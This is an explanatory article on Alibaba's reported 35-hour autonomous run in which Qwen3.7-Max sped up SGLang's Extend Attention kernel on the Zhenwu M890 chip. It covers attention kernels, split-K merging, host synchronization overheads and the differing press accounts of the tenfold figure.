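# Qwen3.7-Max's 35-hour autonomous kernel optimization on Alibaba's Zhenwu M890 chip

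## Background: attention kernels, the Zhenwu M890 and coding agents

Qwen3.7-Max is a large language model that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, announced in May 2026. At the launch, Alibaba reported that the model had worked alone for about 35 hours on an attention kernel for the Zhenwu M890, one of the company's own AI chips, and had made it ten times as fast. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on an accelerator chip. Attention is the operation that a language model uses to relate each piece of text to the text before it. A company that serves a model to many users runs the same few kernels repeatedly, so faster kernels let it respond sooner or use fewer chips.

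### How an accelerator runs a kernel

An accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of AI models. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, and most published work on kernels concerns GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) defines a GPU kernel as a function that many threads execute in parallel, typically on matrices. A thread is a single sequence of instructions. Threads are grouped into blocks, and a hardware scheduler assigns the blocks to the chip's cores.

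The number of blocks affects a kernel's speed. Engineers at IBM Research, writing for vLLM (2026), an open-source program for serving language models, describe a GPU with eight cores and twelve pieces of work. Eight pieces run together, then the last four run while half the cores stand idle. A kernel with fewer blocks than the chip has cores leaves some cores idle from the start.

Memory matters more. *PAT* (Yi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the levels of memory in Nvidia's A100, a widely used GPU. Its main memory holds 80 GB, takes about 200 nanoseconds to access and delivers about 2 terabytes a second. Each core also has 192 KB of its own memory, which takes about 20 nanoseconds to access and delivers about 19 terabytes a second. All cores share a 40 MB cache that sits between the two. A good kernel fetches data from main memory in pieces small enough for a core's own memory, and does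 all the work it can on each piece before discarding it. Better kernels fetch the next piece while still calculating with the current one.

An ordinary processor, the host, launches the accelerator's kernels, and each launch takes time. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues, 2025) measured 100 to 300 microseconds of overhead per launch, more than the kernel's own running time on texts shorter than roughly 1,000 tokens. The host can avoid most of this overhead by recording a series of launches once and replaying it, although the recording also fixes the number of blocks. The host and GPU can also lose time waiting for each other. In a case from LMSYS's *Chasing the Batch-1 Floor*, the host waited a median of 485 microseconds at every step for the GPU to finish, and the GPU then sat idle while the host prepared the next step.

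### Attention and the KV cache

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into two phases. In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first new token. In the decode phase, it produces the remaining tokens one by one, each based on all the tokens before it.

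For every token, each attention layer of the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The layer then combines the query of the newest token, q, with the keys and values of all the tokens so far:

Attention(q, K, V) = softmax(qKᵀ/√d) V

K and V are tables with one row per token, and d is the length of a key. The product qKᵀ gives each token a score that measures how relevant it is to the new token. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a manageable range. The softmax function turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive weights that add up to 1, giving token i the weight exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). The output is the weighted average of the rows of V.

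A kernel can compute this without having all the scores at once. It goes through K and V in tiles of a few rows each, keeping track of the highest score so far, the running sum of exponentials and a partial output. When a later tile contains a higher score, the kernel rescales the sum and the partial output. This "tiled softmax" lets it do nearly all its work in the small fast memory.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so serving software stores them in the accelerator's main memory instead of recomputing them. This store is called the KV cache. It avoids repeated computation, but attention must read the whole cache for every new token.

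Ringlein and colleagues based their tests on Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model from Meta. Each of its attention layers has 32 query heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation, and 8 sets of keys and values, each shared by four query heads. Each key or value is 128 numbers long. At two bytes per number, one token's keys and values take up 4,096 bytes in each layer. Those for 32,768 tokens take up about 134 MB, more than three times the size of the A100's shared cache. Reading them from main memory at 2 terabytes a second takes about 67 microseconds per layer for every new token.

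The kernel does little calculation for the amount of data it reads. For each two-byte number, it does one multiplication and one addition per query head, or about four operations per byte when four heads share the data. Accelerators can do well over a hundred operations in the time they need to read one byte, so most of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle. Such a kernel is memory-bound, meaning that its speed depends almost entirely on how fast it can read data. Prefill is usually limited by arithmetic instead, because the many tokens of a prompt all use the same keys and values.

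Yi and colleagues describe two ways to speed up a memory-bound kernel: move less data, or use more of the available bandwidth. They found that when requests in a batch began with the same text, FlashAttention, a standard attention library, read 4.3 to 8.7 times as much of the cache as it needed to. This happened because every query went to its own block of threads, and every block fetched the shared text again. A kernel can use more bandwidth by keeping all the cores busy, for instance by dividing one long cache among several of them. In their measurements on two small models, attention took up to 53% of the total time to answer requests.

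### Extend Attention and multi-token prediction

SGLang is open-source software for serving language models. It batches users' requests, runs the model and manages the KV cache. *Implement Flash Attention Backend in SGLang*, a contributor's guide to the code, covers two modes of attention. In decode mode, each request has one new token. In extend mode, a request can have several, as when a user adds a message to a conversation already in the cache.

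Extend Attention is the SGLang operation for this second mode. Each new token attends to the tokens already stored, called the prefix, and to the new tokens before it. When the prefix is long, reading it accounts for nearly all the work. In the test that Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7* describes, the prefix was up to 32,000 tokens long, and the new tokens came from multi-token prediction (MTP).

MTP lets a large model produce more than one token per pass. A small draft model, often a single extra layer, guesses the next several tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in one pass, and the software keeps those before the first one that fails. In LMSYS's set-up, the draft model proposes six tokens. In one series of trials, an average of 3.45 tokens were accepted per pass with six drafted, compared with 3.37 with five and 3.11 with four. Because the gains shrink this quickly, the number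 of new tokens in each request stays small.

Checking extra drafted tokens adds little time, because the large model reads its weights from memory once per pass whether it checks four tokens or six. Each additional drafted token lengthened a pass by only 4 to 9%. Attention can save memory reads in the same way. The six drafted tokens have different queries but need the same stored prefix, so a kernel can load each tile of the prefix once and use it for all six, while a kernel that handles them separately may fetch the prefix six times. In the Llama example, sharing the loads raises the work from about 4 operations per byte to about 24, which still leaves the kernel memory-bound.

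A kernel designed for long prompts can also waste memory on padding in this case. Yi and colleagues point out that some kernels always process queries in groups of 64 and pad any group that isn't full. Six tokens and four heads make only 24 queries, so the other 40 places would be padding, taking up fast memory that the kernel could have used for keys and values.

### Triton, and why a portable kernel can be slow

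Programmers have traditionally written fast GPU kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Triton is a Python-like alternative. The programmer describes operations on tiles of data, and the compiler manages the threads, fast memory and much of the other hardware detail. An autotuner can then try many tile sizes on a given chip and keep the fastest. The same source code runs on chips from several makers. It is also short. vLLM's attention kernel in Triton has about 800 lines, while FlashAttention 3 has around 70,000.

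SGLang contains several interchangeable versions of attention. *Attention Backends Deep Dive*, another guide to its code, lists different defaults for different generations of Nvidia GPU, with Triton as the "portable fallback". On Nvidia hardware, the Triton version was slower than FlashAttention 3 in every scenario that SGLang's contributors tested. For a chip that has no specialised library, it is a natural starting point. Alibaba also used it as the reference kernel for measuring the speedup in its run.

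A Triton kernel that gives correct answers can still be very slow, even on a familiar chip. The first attention kernel that Ringlein and colleagues wrote reached 19.7% of FlashAttention 3's performance on an Nvidia H100. They then grouped queries that share keys and values, spread long caches over more cores, used a fixed number of blocks and tuned the tile sizes. These changes raised performance about fivefold, to between 98.6% and 105.9% of FlashAttention 3's, in the same language and on the same chip. On AMD's MI300, the finished kernel was about 5.8 times as fast as earlier implementations. Human engineers have already made plain attention kernels five or six times as fast, so a large speedup over a Triton baseline does not by itself imply a new idea.

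An unfamiliar chip adds its own difficulties. Meta's engineers have brought Triton to MTIA 2i, an accelerator Meta designed for its own use, which differs a good deal from a GPU. Its cores send commands to specialised units that each work on a whole block of data, and software has to manage fast memory that a GPU's hardware would partly manage. *Triton for MTIA* (Zhu, Yan et al., 2026) describes the chip's quick route for moving data in regular patterns. If the compiler cannot recognise the pattern in a kernel's code, the kernel still gives the same results, but small general-purpose cores have to load the values, and they use much less of the memory's bandwidth.

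The team moved 16 Triton kernels from GPUs to MTIA. Eleven worked directly and were fast enough. Of the other five, two calculated memory addresses in a way that ruled out the fast path, and one gave results outside the permitted error. The most complex kernels needed a different strategy that reused data explicitly and divided the work differently. Some kernels had also relied on certain GPUs putting zeros in places that a program had left undefined. MTIA left those places unset, so the kernels produced wrong numbers. How much of this applies to Alibaba's chip depends on how closely it resembles a GPU, but in general, code can run correctly on a new chip while its design still suits the old one.

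### The Zhenwu M890

The Zhenwu M890 is an accelerator for training and running AI models. T-Head, Alibaba's chip design subsidiary, introduced it on 20 May 2026, at the same event as Qwen3.7-Max. According to Alibaba (2026), it has 144 GB of memory, exchanges data with other chips at 800 GB a second and delivers three times the performance of its predecessor, the Zhenwu 810E. It supports number formats from 32 bits down to 4. Alibaba also sells it in a server with 128 of the chips in one rack.

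Alibaba's article describes the 144 GB as "on-chip" memory, but the press release that Zawya carried calls it "GPU memory", and a capacity that large can only be the big, comparatively slow kind. The 800 GB a second is the speed between one chip and another. How fast a kernel on a single chip can read a KV cache depends instead on the bandwidth between the chip and its own memory. Neither announcement gives that bandwidth or the number of cores. The press release describes the design only as T-Head's "proprietary parallel computing architecture", with its own software stack, SAIL.

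T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary, dates from 2018 and is central to Alibaba's effort to rely less on Nvidia, whose best chips US export rules keep out of China. By May 2026 it had shipped more than 560,000 Zhenwu chips, and over 400 customers outside Alibaba were using them. At the time of the run, Alibaba owned the model, the chip and the cloud service that hosted them. CNA's *Alibaba AI chip unit T-Head files for Hong Kong IPO* reported in November that T-Head had filed confidentially on 11 September for a stock market listing, as part of a spin-off that still needed regulatory approval. Alibaba says the M890's successor, the V900, has three times its performance and expects mass production in the first quarter of 2027, according to The Standard's *Alibaba's chip unit T-Head eyes US$3 billion Hong Kong IPO in 2027*.

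### Coding agents

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers run it inside software called a harness. The harness sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to use one of the tools, for example to edit a file or run a command. The harness carries out the request, adds the output to the text the model has seen so far, and prompts the model for its next step. This repeats until the harness ends the session.

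In kernel work, the agent writes a version of the kernel and compiles it. If compilation fails, it gets the error message and tries again. If compilation succeeds, a test program compares the kernel's output with the reference output and measures its running time, and the agent uses the result to decide what to change in the next version. Each such test is called a kernel evaluation. The agent has to learn about an unfamiliar chip from these results. Because the model's weights stay fixed, it has to keep what it learns in its working text, which has a maximum length, or in files it can reread.

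Harnesses differ in the tools they offer and in how long they let an agent continue. For some of its coding tests, Alibaba Cloud used a harness with a command line and a file editor. On KernelBench L3, a set of 50 kernel-writing problems, the company allowed 500 tool calls per problem and stopped the agent after 100 turns without an improvement. On the M890 task, a session ended after five rounds in a row without a tool call. How long an agent works therefore depends on both the model's behavior and the harness's rules.

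## What Alibaba reported about the run

Almost everything outsiders know about the run comes from a few paragraphs of the blog post in which Alibaba's Qwen team announced the model in May 2026. Alibaba Cloud publishes them under the heading "Self-Evolving in the Wild", though the model spent the 35 hours changing the kernel rather than itself.

### The task and its materials

The team gave Qwen3.7-Max a server in Alibaba's cloud with Zhenwu M890 chips and asked it to speed up SGLang's Extend Attention kernel. The workspace held a task description, SGLang's existing Triton implementation as a reference for what the kernel had to compute, and an evaluation script for testing each new version.

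The model had no hardware documentation, no example kernels for the chip, and no profiling data (measurements of where a program spends its time) from earlier work. Alibaba Cloud said the model's training had not included this hardware either. A human engineer would normally look up the size of the chip's fast memory, the number of cores and the recommended ways of loading data, then study kernels that already run well on it. The model had to work this out from the performance of its own attempts.

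Extend Attention has to handle prefixes of up to 32K entries and batches that mix requests of different lengths. The mix of lengths makes it harder to tune, because a way of dividing the work that suits a 32K prefix can add needless overhead on a short one.

### The pace of the run

Over about 35 hours, the model made 1,158 tool calls and ran 432 kernel evaluations, or about one evaluation every five minutes. If each evaluation took one call, 726 calls were left for everything else, including reading files, editing code, compiling and profiling. That is fewer than two per evaluation, so the model must usually have tested a change soon after making it. These are averages, and the run may have included long stretches of analysis as well as bursts of quick tests.

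Alibaba Cloud reports that the model fixed compilation failures and incorrect results, profiled its kernels to find the slow parts, and redesigned the kernel several times. It was still finding meaningful improvements after more than 30 hours. In its KernelBench L3 tests, the company limited the model to 500 tool calls per problem, which the model would have reached after about 15 hours at the average pace of the M890 run.

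The final kernel was 10.0 times as fast as SGLang's Triton version, by geometric mean over several workloads. The speedup may have been much smaller on some workloads and much larger on others. For example, speedups of 5, 10 and 20 have a geometric mean of 10.

### What "autonomous" covers

Alibaba's newsroom reported that the model worked "without human intervention", and Qwen wrote "zero hand-holding" in its announcement on X. Both phrases describe the 35 hours between the start of the task and the final result. During that time, the model decided what to change at each step, wrote the code and ran the tests. Only the harness prompted it to continue.

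Before the run, the Qwen team picked a kernel that mattered in practice and could be measured automatically, wrote the task description, supplied the harness and put an evaluation script in the workspace. Preparing such a script is a substantial part of kernel work, because someone has to choose representative workloads, decide how much numerical error to accept and find a way to get stable timings. Once the script exists, the engineer or agent has a clear target and can check every idea within minutes.

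According to the Qwen team's post, the model had a working kernel and a way to test replacements for it, in addition to a task description. Some accounts of the launch omit the kernel and the testing setup. Alibaba's newsroom mentions only a task brief, and Huanqiu's *阿里云面向Agentic时代全面升级*, a Chinese news report on the launch, says the model started from zero with only a task description.

The model also depended on software that engineers had already built for T-Head's chips, which Alibaba calls PPUs. Alibaba Cloud's *SDK release notes* list SGLang as supported by one version of the PPU development kit, and record a fix to a profiler that had been giving abnormal performance data. Alibaba Cloud's *inference-xpu-pytorch 25.11* describes ready-made packages for running language models on PPUs, dated from November 2025 to January 2026. They include SGLang, Triton, the FlashAttention library and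 version 12.9 of Nvidia's CUDA.

Neither document names the M890, so the server in the run may have had somewhat different software. Still, the model probably did not have to get an untried chip working before it could start on the kernel. The presence of CUDA also suggests that programmers can write for PPUs much as they do for Nvidia's GPUs. A language model will have seen a great deal of CUDA code and many descriptions of fast attention kernels in its training, so Qwen3.7-Max may already have had much of the knowledge it needed to program the chip, even though the hardware was new to it.

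Alibaba hasn't reported whether the model could use the internet during the run, or whether it could read the source code of libraries installed on the server. For KernelBench L3, the company restricted internet access to Nvidia's official CUDA documentation and the code of CUTLASS, Nvidia's collection of building blocks for kernels. The M890 workspace contained no documentation or example kernels, but a model with open internet access could have searched for both.

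### Differing accounts of the tenfold figure

The press soon repeated the tenfold figure, but reports differed on what had become faster and what code it was compared with. ChinaZ (2026), a Chinese technology site, and Huanqiu reported the figure on launch day. TechNode, which covers Chinese technology in English, published a short item. Longer accounts followed in The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours to optimize code* and in *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

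| Account | What became about ten times faster | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud (the Qwen team's post) | The Extend Attention kernel, averaged over several workloads | SGLang's official Triton implementation |
| Alibaba (newsroom) | An AI computing kernel | The chip manufacturer's "official version" |
| ChinaZ | The inference kernel | SGLang's official Triton reference implementation |
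| Huanqiu | An AI computing kernel | "The official version", with no owner named |
| TechNode | Inference speed | "The previous version" |
| The Decoder | An attention kernel | The Triton reference implementation |
| *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* | An attention kernel | "A standard reference implementation" |

The Qwen team's description is more reliable, because the team ran the test and its post names both the operation and the baseline. The newsroom's wording amounts to a much stronger claim. Engineers who know the hardware well would normally write a chip manufacturer's own kernel, so a tenfold improvement on it would be far more surprising than one on a portable Triton kernel. The Qwen team reported no comparison with any kernel T-Head wrote for the chip, or with the FlashAttention library in Alibaba's PPU packages.

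The newsroom's description may have started as a translation error. ChinaZ wrote of the official reference implementation in SGLang, which Huanqiu shortened to 官方版本, "the official version". Someone working from the shorter phrase could easily have taken it to mean the chip manufacturer's version. The newsroom may instead have meant the copy of SGLang that Alibaba distributes for its PPUs. In that case both descriptions would refer to the same Triton kernel, though few readers of the newsroom article would have guessed it.

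TechNode's phrase is misleading in a different way. Inference speed usually means how fast a whole model produces its answers, and attention is only one part of that work. If attention takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes ten times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/10)

The largest share that Yi and colleagues measured for attention was 53%. With f = 0.53, the formula gives a factor of 1.9, so even then a tenfold faster kernel would not quite double the model's speed. The Qwen team gave no figure for the speed of a complete model. Readers could also take "the previous version" to mean an earlier Qwen model or chip. The M890's threefold gain over its predecessor is a separate claim about the hardware.

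Alibaba's announcements also differ on how finished the kernel was. The Qwen team's post uses "production-grade" to describe SGLang's existing Extend Attention kernel, while the newsroom's article uses it to describe the kernel the model wrote. Neither account reports that Alibaba put the new kernel into service or that SGLang's developers adopted it.

Alibaba's press release from the same day leaves out the tenfold figure. It presents the run as a general ability of the model, which Alibaba claims can work for up to 35 hours and make over 1,000 tool calls "without performance degradation". The kernel run is one example of a session that long, so it doesn't show how often the model could repeat it or how the model would do on a task without an automatic test.

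### What Alibaba has not published

Alibaba has not released the source code of the final kernel or the evaluation script, so outsiders can't run the kernel on other inputs, check its accuracy or see whether it relies on peculiarities of the test. They also can't tell how the script measured time or how much numerical error it allowed.

The Qwen team also said little about the workloads, giving only the maximum prefix length and the use of multi-token prediction. It left out the number of requests in a batch, the number of query heads, the length of each key, the number of new tokens per request and the number precision, all of which affect an attention kernel's speed. For example, a cache with one byte per number takes half as long to read as one with two. The team reported the ratio between the new kernel's speed and the old one's, but not their running times. Without the running times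 and workload details, a reader can't work out how much of the chip's memory bandwidth either kernel used.

Alibaba Cloud also does not name the harness used for the run, although it names the one used for several other tests in the same post. It says the five-round rule ended some other models' sessions early, but does not say what ended Qwen3.7-Max's session after 35 hours. The session may have ended under the same rule, reached a time limit or been stopped by the team.

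Alibaba ran the task with five models and reported one speedup for each. Qwen3.7-Max was first at 10.0x and GLM 5.1 was second at 7.3x. Alibaba did not say whether each figure came from a single session or from the best of several, though it reported an average of five runs for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Results of long agent sessions can vary a good deal because an early design choice affects everything after it. If 10.0x was the best of many attempts, it would be a poor guide to what a user could expect from one.

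Alibaba hasn't published a token count either, but other figures give a rough idea of the cost. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, measured the model's output at about 208 tokens a second. At that speed, 35 hours of nonstop writing would have produced about 26 million tokens, which would have cost around $200 at the list price of $7.50 per million. The model also had to reread its earlier work at each step, which costs extra. Even if all 1,158 calls had carried the maximum of 1 million tokens at the cached price of $0.25 per million, this would have added only about $290. So the charge for the model was probably a few hundred dollars at most, assuming that the session ran at the public speed and reused its cached text. The chips would have been an additional cost.

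The limit of 1 million tokens works out to about 860 tokens for each of the 1,158 tool calls, which would have to cover the model's reasoning, its code and the output of its tools. A kernel several hundred lines long can take up several thousand tokens each time the model writes it out. The harness therefore probably shortened or summarised earlier parts of the session, or the model kept notes in files. Alibaba Cloud credits the model with keeping a coherent strategy throughout but doesn't describe how this worked, and the harness may be partly responsible.

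A full log would answer most of these questions, but the post instead has a chart of the speedup over time and the main changes in the kernel's structure. Tabbit's *Qwen3.7-Max* (2026), a review from a company that makes a web browser, also notes the lack of complete prompts, records of failed attempts and a package others could run.

### Reception and the promised technical report

Two of the longer press accounts noted that all the evidence came from Alibaba. The Decoder reported that every result in the announcement was self-reported, and *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* described the kernel run as an internal test that independent benchmarks had not yet validated. Artificial Analysis had scored the model's general ability at 56.6 on its own index, the highest for any Chinese model, but had not yet tested it on its benchmark of long agentic tasks.

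The Decoder also mentioned a forthcoming technical report. The Qwen team had promised a report on how the model improved as the team trained it on a larger and more varied set of tasks, but never said that it would cover the kernel run.

No technical report on Qwen3.7 appears to have come out since. By August 2026, Qwen's code repository listed blog posts and model descriptions for the series but no technical report. This is weak evidence on its own, because the repository covers models with downloadable weights and Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen3.7-Max. A later technical report from the team, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), describes the design and training of a different model.

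By then the team had moved on to Qwen3.8-Max and to longer demonstrations. Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026) contains a translation of the August announcement. In one test, the new model had to design a small cryptographic circuit with as few logic gates as possible. As in the kernel run, it started with materials such as a task description, an outline of the circuit without its internal logic, and an evaluation script. Over about 500 interactions and 71 evaluations, the model reduced its first working design from 8,298 gates to 678. In another test, it spent about 16 days developing a command-line coding tool. The team published the complete record of that project on GitHub, including 265 saved changes to the code.

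## How the model rewrote the kernel

Alibaba Cloud writes in its launch post only that the model redesigned the kernel several times, but a chart in the post names the main changes. The model split the stored prefix among all the chip's cores, stopped allocating memory on every call, stopped making the host wait for data from the accelerator, and finally had one block of threads process four new tokens together. Without the code, readers can only infer the details from how the same techniques work in other attention kernels.

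### The speedup over time

*The Stack Completes*, from the English-language newsletter China AI Dispatch, gives the speedup at several points in the run. It doesn't name a source for these figures, but they presumably come from the same chart. They start at 0.33x, which means the model's early version took about three times as long as the reference kernel.

| Part of the run | Speedup over the reference | Gain within this part | Running time at the end (reference = 100) |
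|---|---|---|---|
| First two hours | 0.33x to 2.58x | 7.8x | 39 |
| Up to hour five | 2.58x to 5.37x | 2.1x | 19 |
| Not described | 5.37x to 6.85x | 1.28x | 15 |
| The next twenty hours | 6.85x to 8.50x | 1.24x | 12 |
| Hours 32 to 35 | 8.50x to 10x | 1.18x | 10 |

The gains multiply to make the final kernel about 30 times as fast as the model's early version. By hour five, the model had made about 90% of the eventual saving in running time. The remaining 30 hours made the kernel 1.9 times as fast as it was at hour five, which is still worthwhile because it nearly halves the chip time that attention needs.

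Progress sped up near the end, however. The kernel's speed grew by about 1% an hour in the twenty-hour stretch and by more than 5% an hour in the last three hours. At the run's average pace, the model would have run about 250 kernel evaluations in the long stretch and fewer than 40 in the final one. ChinaZ reported that the model began a key redesign on its own initiative after more than 30 hours, which fits a late jump better than slow tuning would.

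The newsletter links only this last gain to a redesign. The chart's other three changes may explain the earlier gains in the same order, but neither account confirms this or explains the rise from 5.37x to 6.85x.

The low starting point also suggests that the model wrote a new kernel rather than editing SGLang's Triton code, because an edited version would have started at about 1x. The chart's references to cudaMalloc and cudaMemcpy support this. C and C++ programs call these functions to manage an accelerator's memory under CUDA, but code inside a Triton kernel does not.

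### Splitting the prefix among the cores

The first change in the chart is Split-K, which spread the work over all 36 of the chip's cores. The name comes from matrix multiplication, where each number in the product is a sum over a dimension that the two matrices share, usually called K. If the product has too few numbers to occupy the whole chip, programmers can split each sum into parts, give the parts to different cores and combine the results. In attention, the long sum runs over the stored tokens, so Split-K cuts the prefix into chunks of tokens.

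The technique is useful because an attention kernel runs very few blocks when there are only a few new tokens. In vLLM's *triton prefill attention*, a Triton kernel comparable to the reference, the host launches one block for each combination of request, head and group of new tokens. A long prompt contains many groups, but with multi-token prediction each request has only a few new tokens, which fit into one group. The number of blocks therefore equals the number of requests times the number of heads, regardless of the prefix length.

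In an illustrative case with one request and 8 heads, the kernel has 8 blocks, so 8 cores each process 32,768 tokens while the other 28 are idle. Splitting each head's prefix into 9 chunks of about 3,641 tokens gives 72 blocks, or two per core. Each core then processes about 7,282 tokens, and the kernel runs 4.5 times as fast, provided the memory can supply all the cores at once.

More chunks do not always help. With 4 chunks per head, 32 blocks run at once and the kernel is 4 times as fast as the original. With 5 chunks, there are 40 blocks. If each core runs one block at a time, 36 run together and the other four run afterwards. Each block is a fifth of the original length, but the chip needs two rounds, so the speedup falls to 2.5. The model therefore needed the chip's core count. A CUDA program can look this up on an Nvidia chip with a standard function, and T-Head's software may well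 offer the same.

Splitting attention is harder than splitting an ordinary sum, because each token's softmax weight depends on the scores of all the other tokens. A core that has read only one chunk doesn't know the final weights. It can, however, save three things that allow a later step to compute the right answer. For a single query, let sᵢ be the score of token i and vᵢ its value. For chunk j, the core computes

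mⱼ = max sᵢ

ℓⱼ = Σ exp(sᵢ − mⱼ)

aⱼ = Σ exp(sᵢ − mⱼ) vᵢ

with the maximum and both sums taken over the tokens in that chunk. Here mⱼ is the chunk's highest score, ℓⱼ is its sum of exponentials and aⱼ is its weighted sum of values, before any division. When all the chunks are ready, the merging step computes

m = max mⱼ

ℓ = Σ exp(mⱼ − m) ℓⱼ

a = Σ exp(mⱼ − m) aⱼ

output = a / ℓ

this time over all the chunks. The factor exp(mⱼ − m) puts every chunk on the same scale. Multiplying it by exp(sᵢ − mⱼ) gives exp(sᵢ − m), in which the chunk's own maximum no longer appears. So ℓ is the sum of exp(sᵢ − m) over the whole prefix, and a is the matching weighted sum of values. Both contain a common factor exp(−m), which cancels in the division. What remains is Σ exp(sᵢ) vᵢ / Σ exp(sᵢ), the ordinary attention formula.

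For example, suppose four tokens have scores whose exponentials are 1, 2, 4 and 1, and values 4, 10, 6 and 2. Computed in one go, the output is (4 + 20 + 24 + 2) / 8 = 6.25. If the first two tokens are in one chunk and the last two in another, each chunk divides its exponentials by its largest one. The largest is 2 in the first chunk, so ℓ₁ = 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and a₁ = 2 + 10 = 12. It is 4 in the second, so ℓ₂ = 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and a₂ = 6 + 0.5 = 6.5. To correct for the different maximums, the merging step multiplies the first chunk's results by 2/4. This gives ℓ = 0.75 + 1.25 = 2 and a = 6 + 6.5 = 12.5, and the output is again 6.25. Averaging the two chunks' separate outputs, 8 and 5.2, would have given 6.6.

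Subtracting the maximum keeps the numbers within range without changing the mathematical result. The exponential of a score is too large for the common 16-bit floating-point format when the score is above about 11, and too large for the 32-bit format when the score is above about 88. After the subtraction, no exponential is larger than 1. The merged result can still differ from the unsplit one in its last digits, because computers round at every step and splitting changes the order of the steps.

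The merge needs little memory traffic. For each chunk, head and new token, a core saves 128 numbers for the weighted values, plus the maximum and the sum. In the example with 8 heads and 9 chunks, four new tokens would produce 288 such sets. At four bytes per number, they would take up about 150 KB, roughly a thousandth of the 134 MB of keys and values that the kernel reads. The main drawback is that the merge can't start until every chunk has finished, and it often needs another kernel launch. On a prefix of a few hundred tokens, the extra launch may take more time than the splitting saves.

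Programmers already used this method widely on other chips. In 2025, Ringlein and colleagues spread long caches over more cores in their Triton kernel. Yi and colleagues split only the longest caches and merged the parts with a small separate kernel, which they found added negligible overhead. The kernel library ejkernel has a routine setting for splitting, num_splits, where 1 turns splitting off and 0 leaves the number of parts to the library.

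Splitting also helps when requests differ in length. If one request has a prefix of 32,000 tokens and the others have 1,000, most cores sit idle while an undivided kernel finishes the long one. In LMSYS's *HPC-Ops × SGLang* (2026), Tencent engineers balanced the load by assigning attention work to cores according to each request's stored length. Alibaba's test also mixed lengths, but the chart doesn't show how the model chose the number of chunks for each request.

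### Removing waits for the host

The next two changes have little to do with attention. They concern the work that the host does each time it calls the kernel.

First, the model replaced repeated calls to cudaMalloc, which reserves accelerator memory, with buffers that it allocated in advance. Reserving memory takes time, and releasing it can force the host to wait until the accelerator finishes its current work. A serving system calls attention in every layer on each pass through the model it serves, so with 32 layers it would repeat these delays 32 times per pass. The host can instead reuse one preallocated buffer for all of those calls.

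Then the model replaced synchronous calls to cudaMemcpy with tensor metadata. A tensor is a block of numbers, such as the table of keys. cudaMemcpy copies data between the host's memory and the accelerator's, and a synchronous call makes the host wait until the copy is complete. Even if the data is only a few bytes, such as the lengths of the prefixes in a batch, the wait wastes a lot of time because of how the host and accelerator normally work together.

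The host usually queues several launches in advance, and the accelerator starts each kernel as soon as the previous one ends. This lets the host prepare new launches while earlier kernels are still running. A synchronous copy prevents this, because the host must wait for the accelerator to finish everything queued ahead of the copy before it receives its few bytes. The accelerator then has nothing to do while the host works out the next launch and sends it.

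Such a pause adds little to the running time of a long calculation but can account for most of a fast attention kernel's. Suppose, for illustration, that each call loses 60 microseconds to the host and that the chip reads memory at 2 terabytes a second, like an A100. With a prefix of 32,768 tokens, reading the cache takes about 67 microseconds, so removing the pause cuts the total from 127 microseconds to 67, a speedup of 1.9 times. With a prefix of 2,048 tokens, reading takes only about 4 microseconds, so the total falls from 64 microseconds to 4, a speedup of about 15 times. The geometric mean of the two speedups is 5.4, although the attention calculation hasn't changed.

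Large teams have the same problem on Nvidia hardware. *Mixture of Kittens*, from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes training a model on Nvidia's GB300 systems, where the GPUs often caught up with the CPUs and then sat idle. Cursor's engineers reduced the CPUs' work and the number of times the CPUs and GPUs had to wait for each other. LMSYS reports that, in the part of a model that sends tokens to specialised subnetworks, preparing metadata, moving tokens, storing intermediate results and launching kernels can together take as long as the main calculation.

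The chart's phrase "tensor metadata" could describe either of two remedies. PyTorch, the library on which SGLang runs, keeps a record of each tensor's shape and number format in the host's memory, so the host can read it without copying anything. The model may have used these shapes to decide how many blocks to launch. Alternatively, the kernel may have read the prefix lengths from a tensor already on the accelerator.

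vLLM's prefill kernel uses both methods. The host gets the number of requests and heads from tensor shapes, and it uses an upper limit on the length to launch enough blocks for the longest request. The kernel receives the exact lengths as a tensor, so each block can read the length of its own request and the host doesn't need it.

Removing the copies also helps with serving. In CUDA, the host can't record and replay a series of launches that includes a synchronous copy, because the replay would have to stop partway through and wait for the host. A kernel that makes such copies may do well in an isolated test but be a poor fit for a real serving system.

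These two changes probably fixed faults in the model's own earlier code, since the reference kernel is unlikely to have had either. PyTorch keeps a pool of accelerator memory and reuses it, so software built on it rarely needs a fresh allocation, and vLLM's similar Triton kernels already receive their lengths as tensors. Adding split-K could have introduced both faults. Split-K has to store partial results, and a simple program would allocate memory for them on each call. The host may also use the prefix lengths to choose the number of chunks, and the simplest way to get them is to copy them back from the accelerator.

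If that is what happened, the two steps help to explain how the model got from 0.33x to well above 1x, but not why the final kernel beat the reference by so much. The gain from removing a mistake is real, and an engineer would have had to find the mistake too, but it is a gain over the model's own draft. The order of the changes would also make sense. After Split-K made the calculation faster, time lost on the host took up a larger share of each call and became easier to see in a profile. SGLang's Triton version could also have had waits in the code around the kernel, but only a profile of it on the M890 would show whether it did.

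### Reading the prefix once for four tokens

In the last redesign, the model had one block handle all four query tokens of a request together. Query tokens here are the new tokens whose attention the kernel has to compute. Having four of them would fit a set-up in which the draft model proposes three tokens and the large model checks them together with the latest confirmed one, but Alibaba has not described the arrangement.

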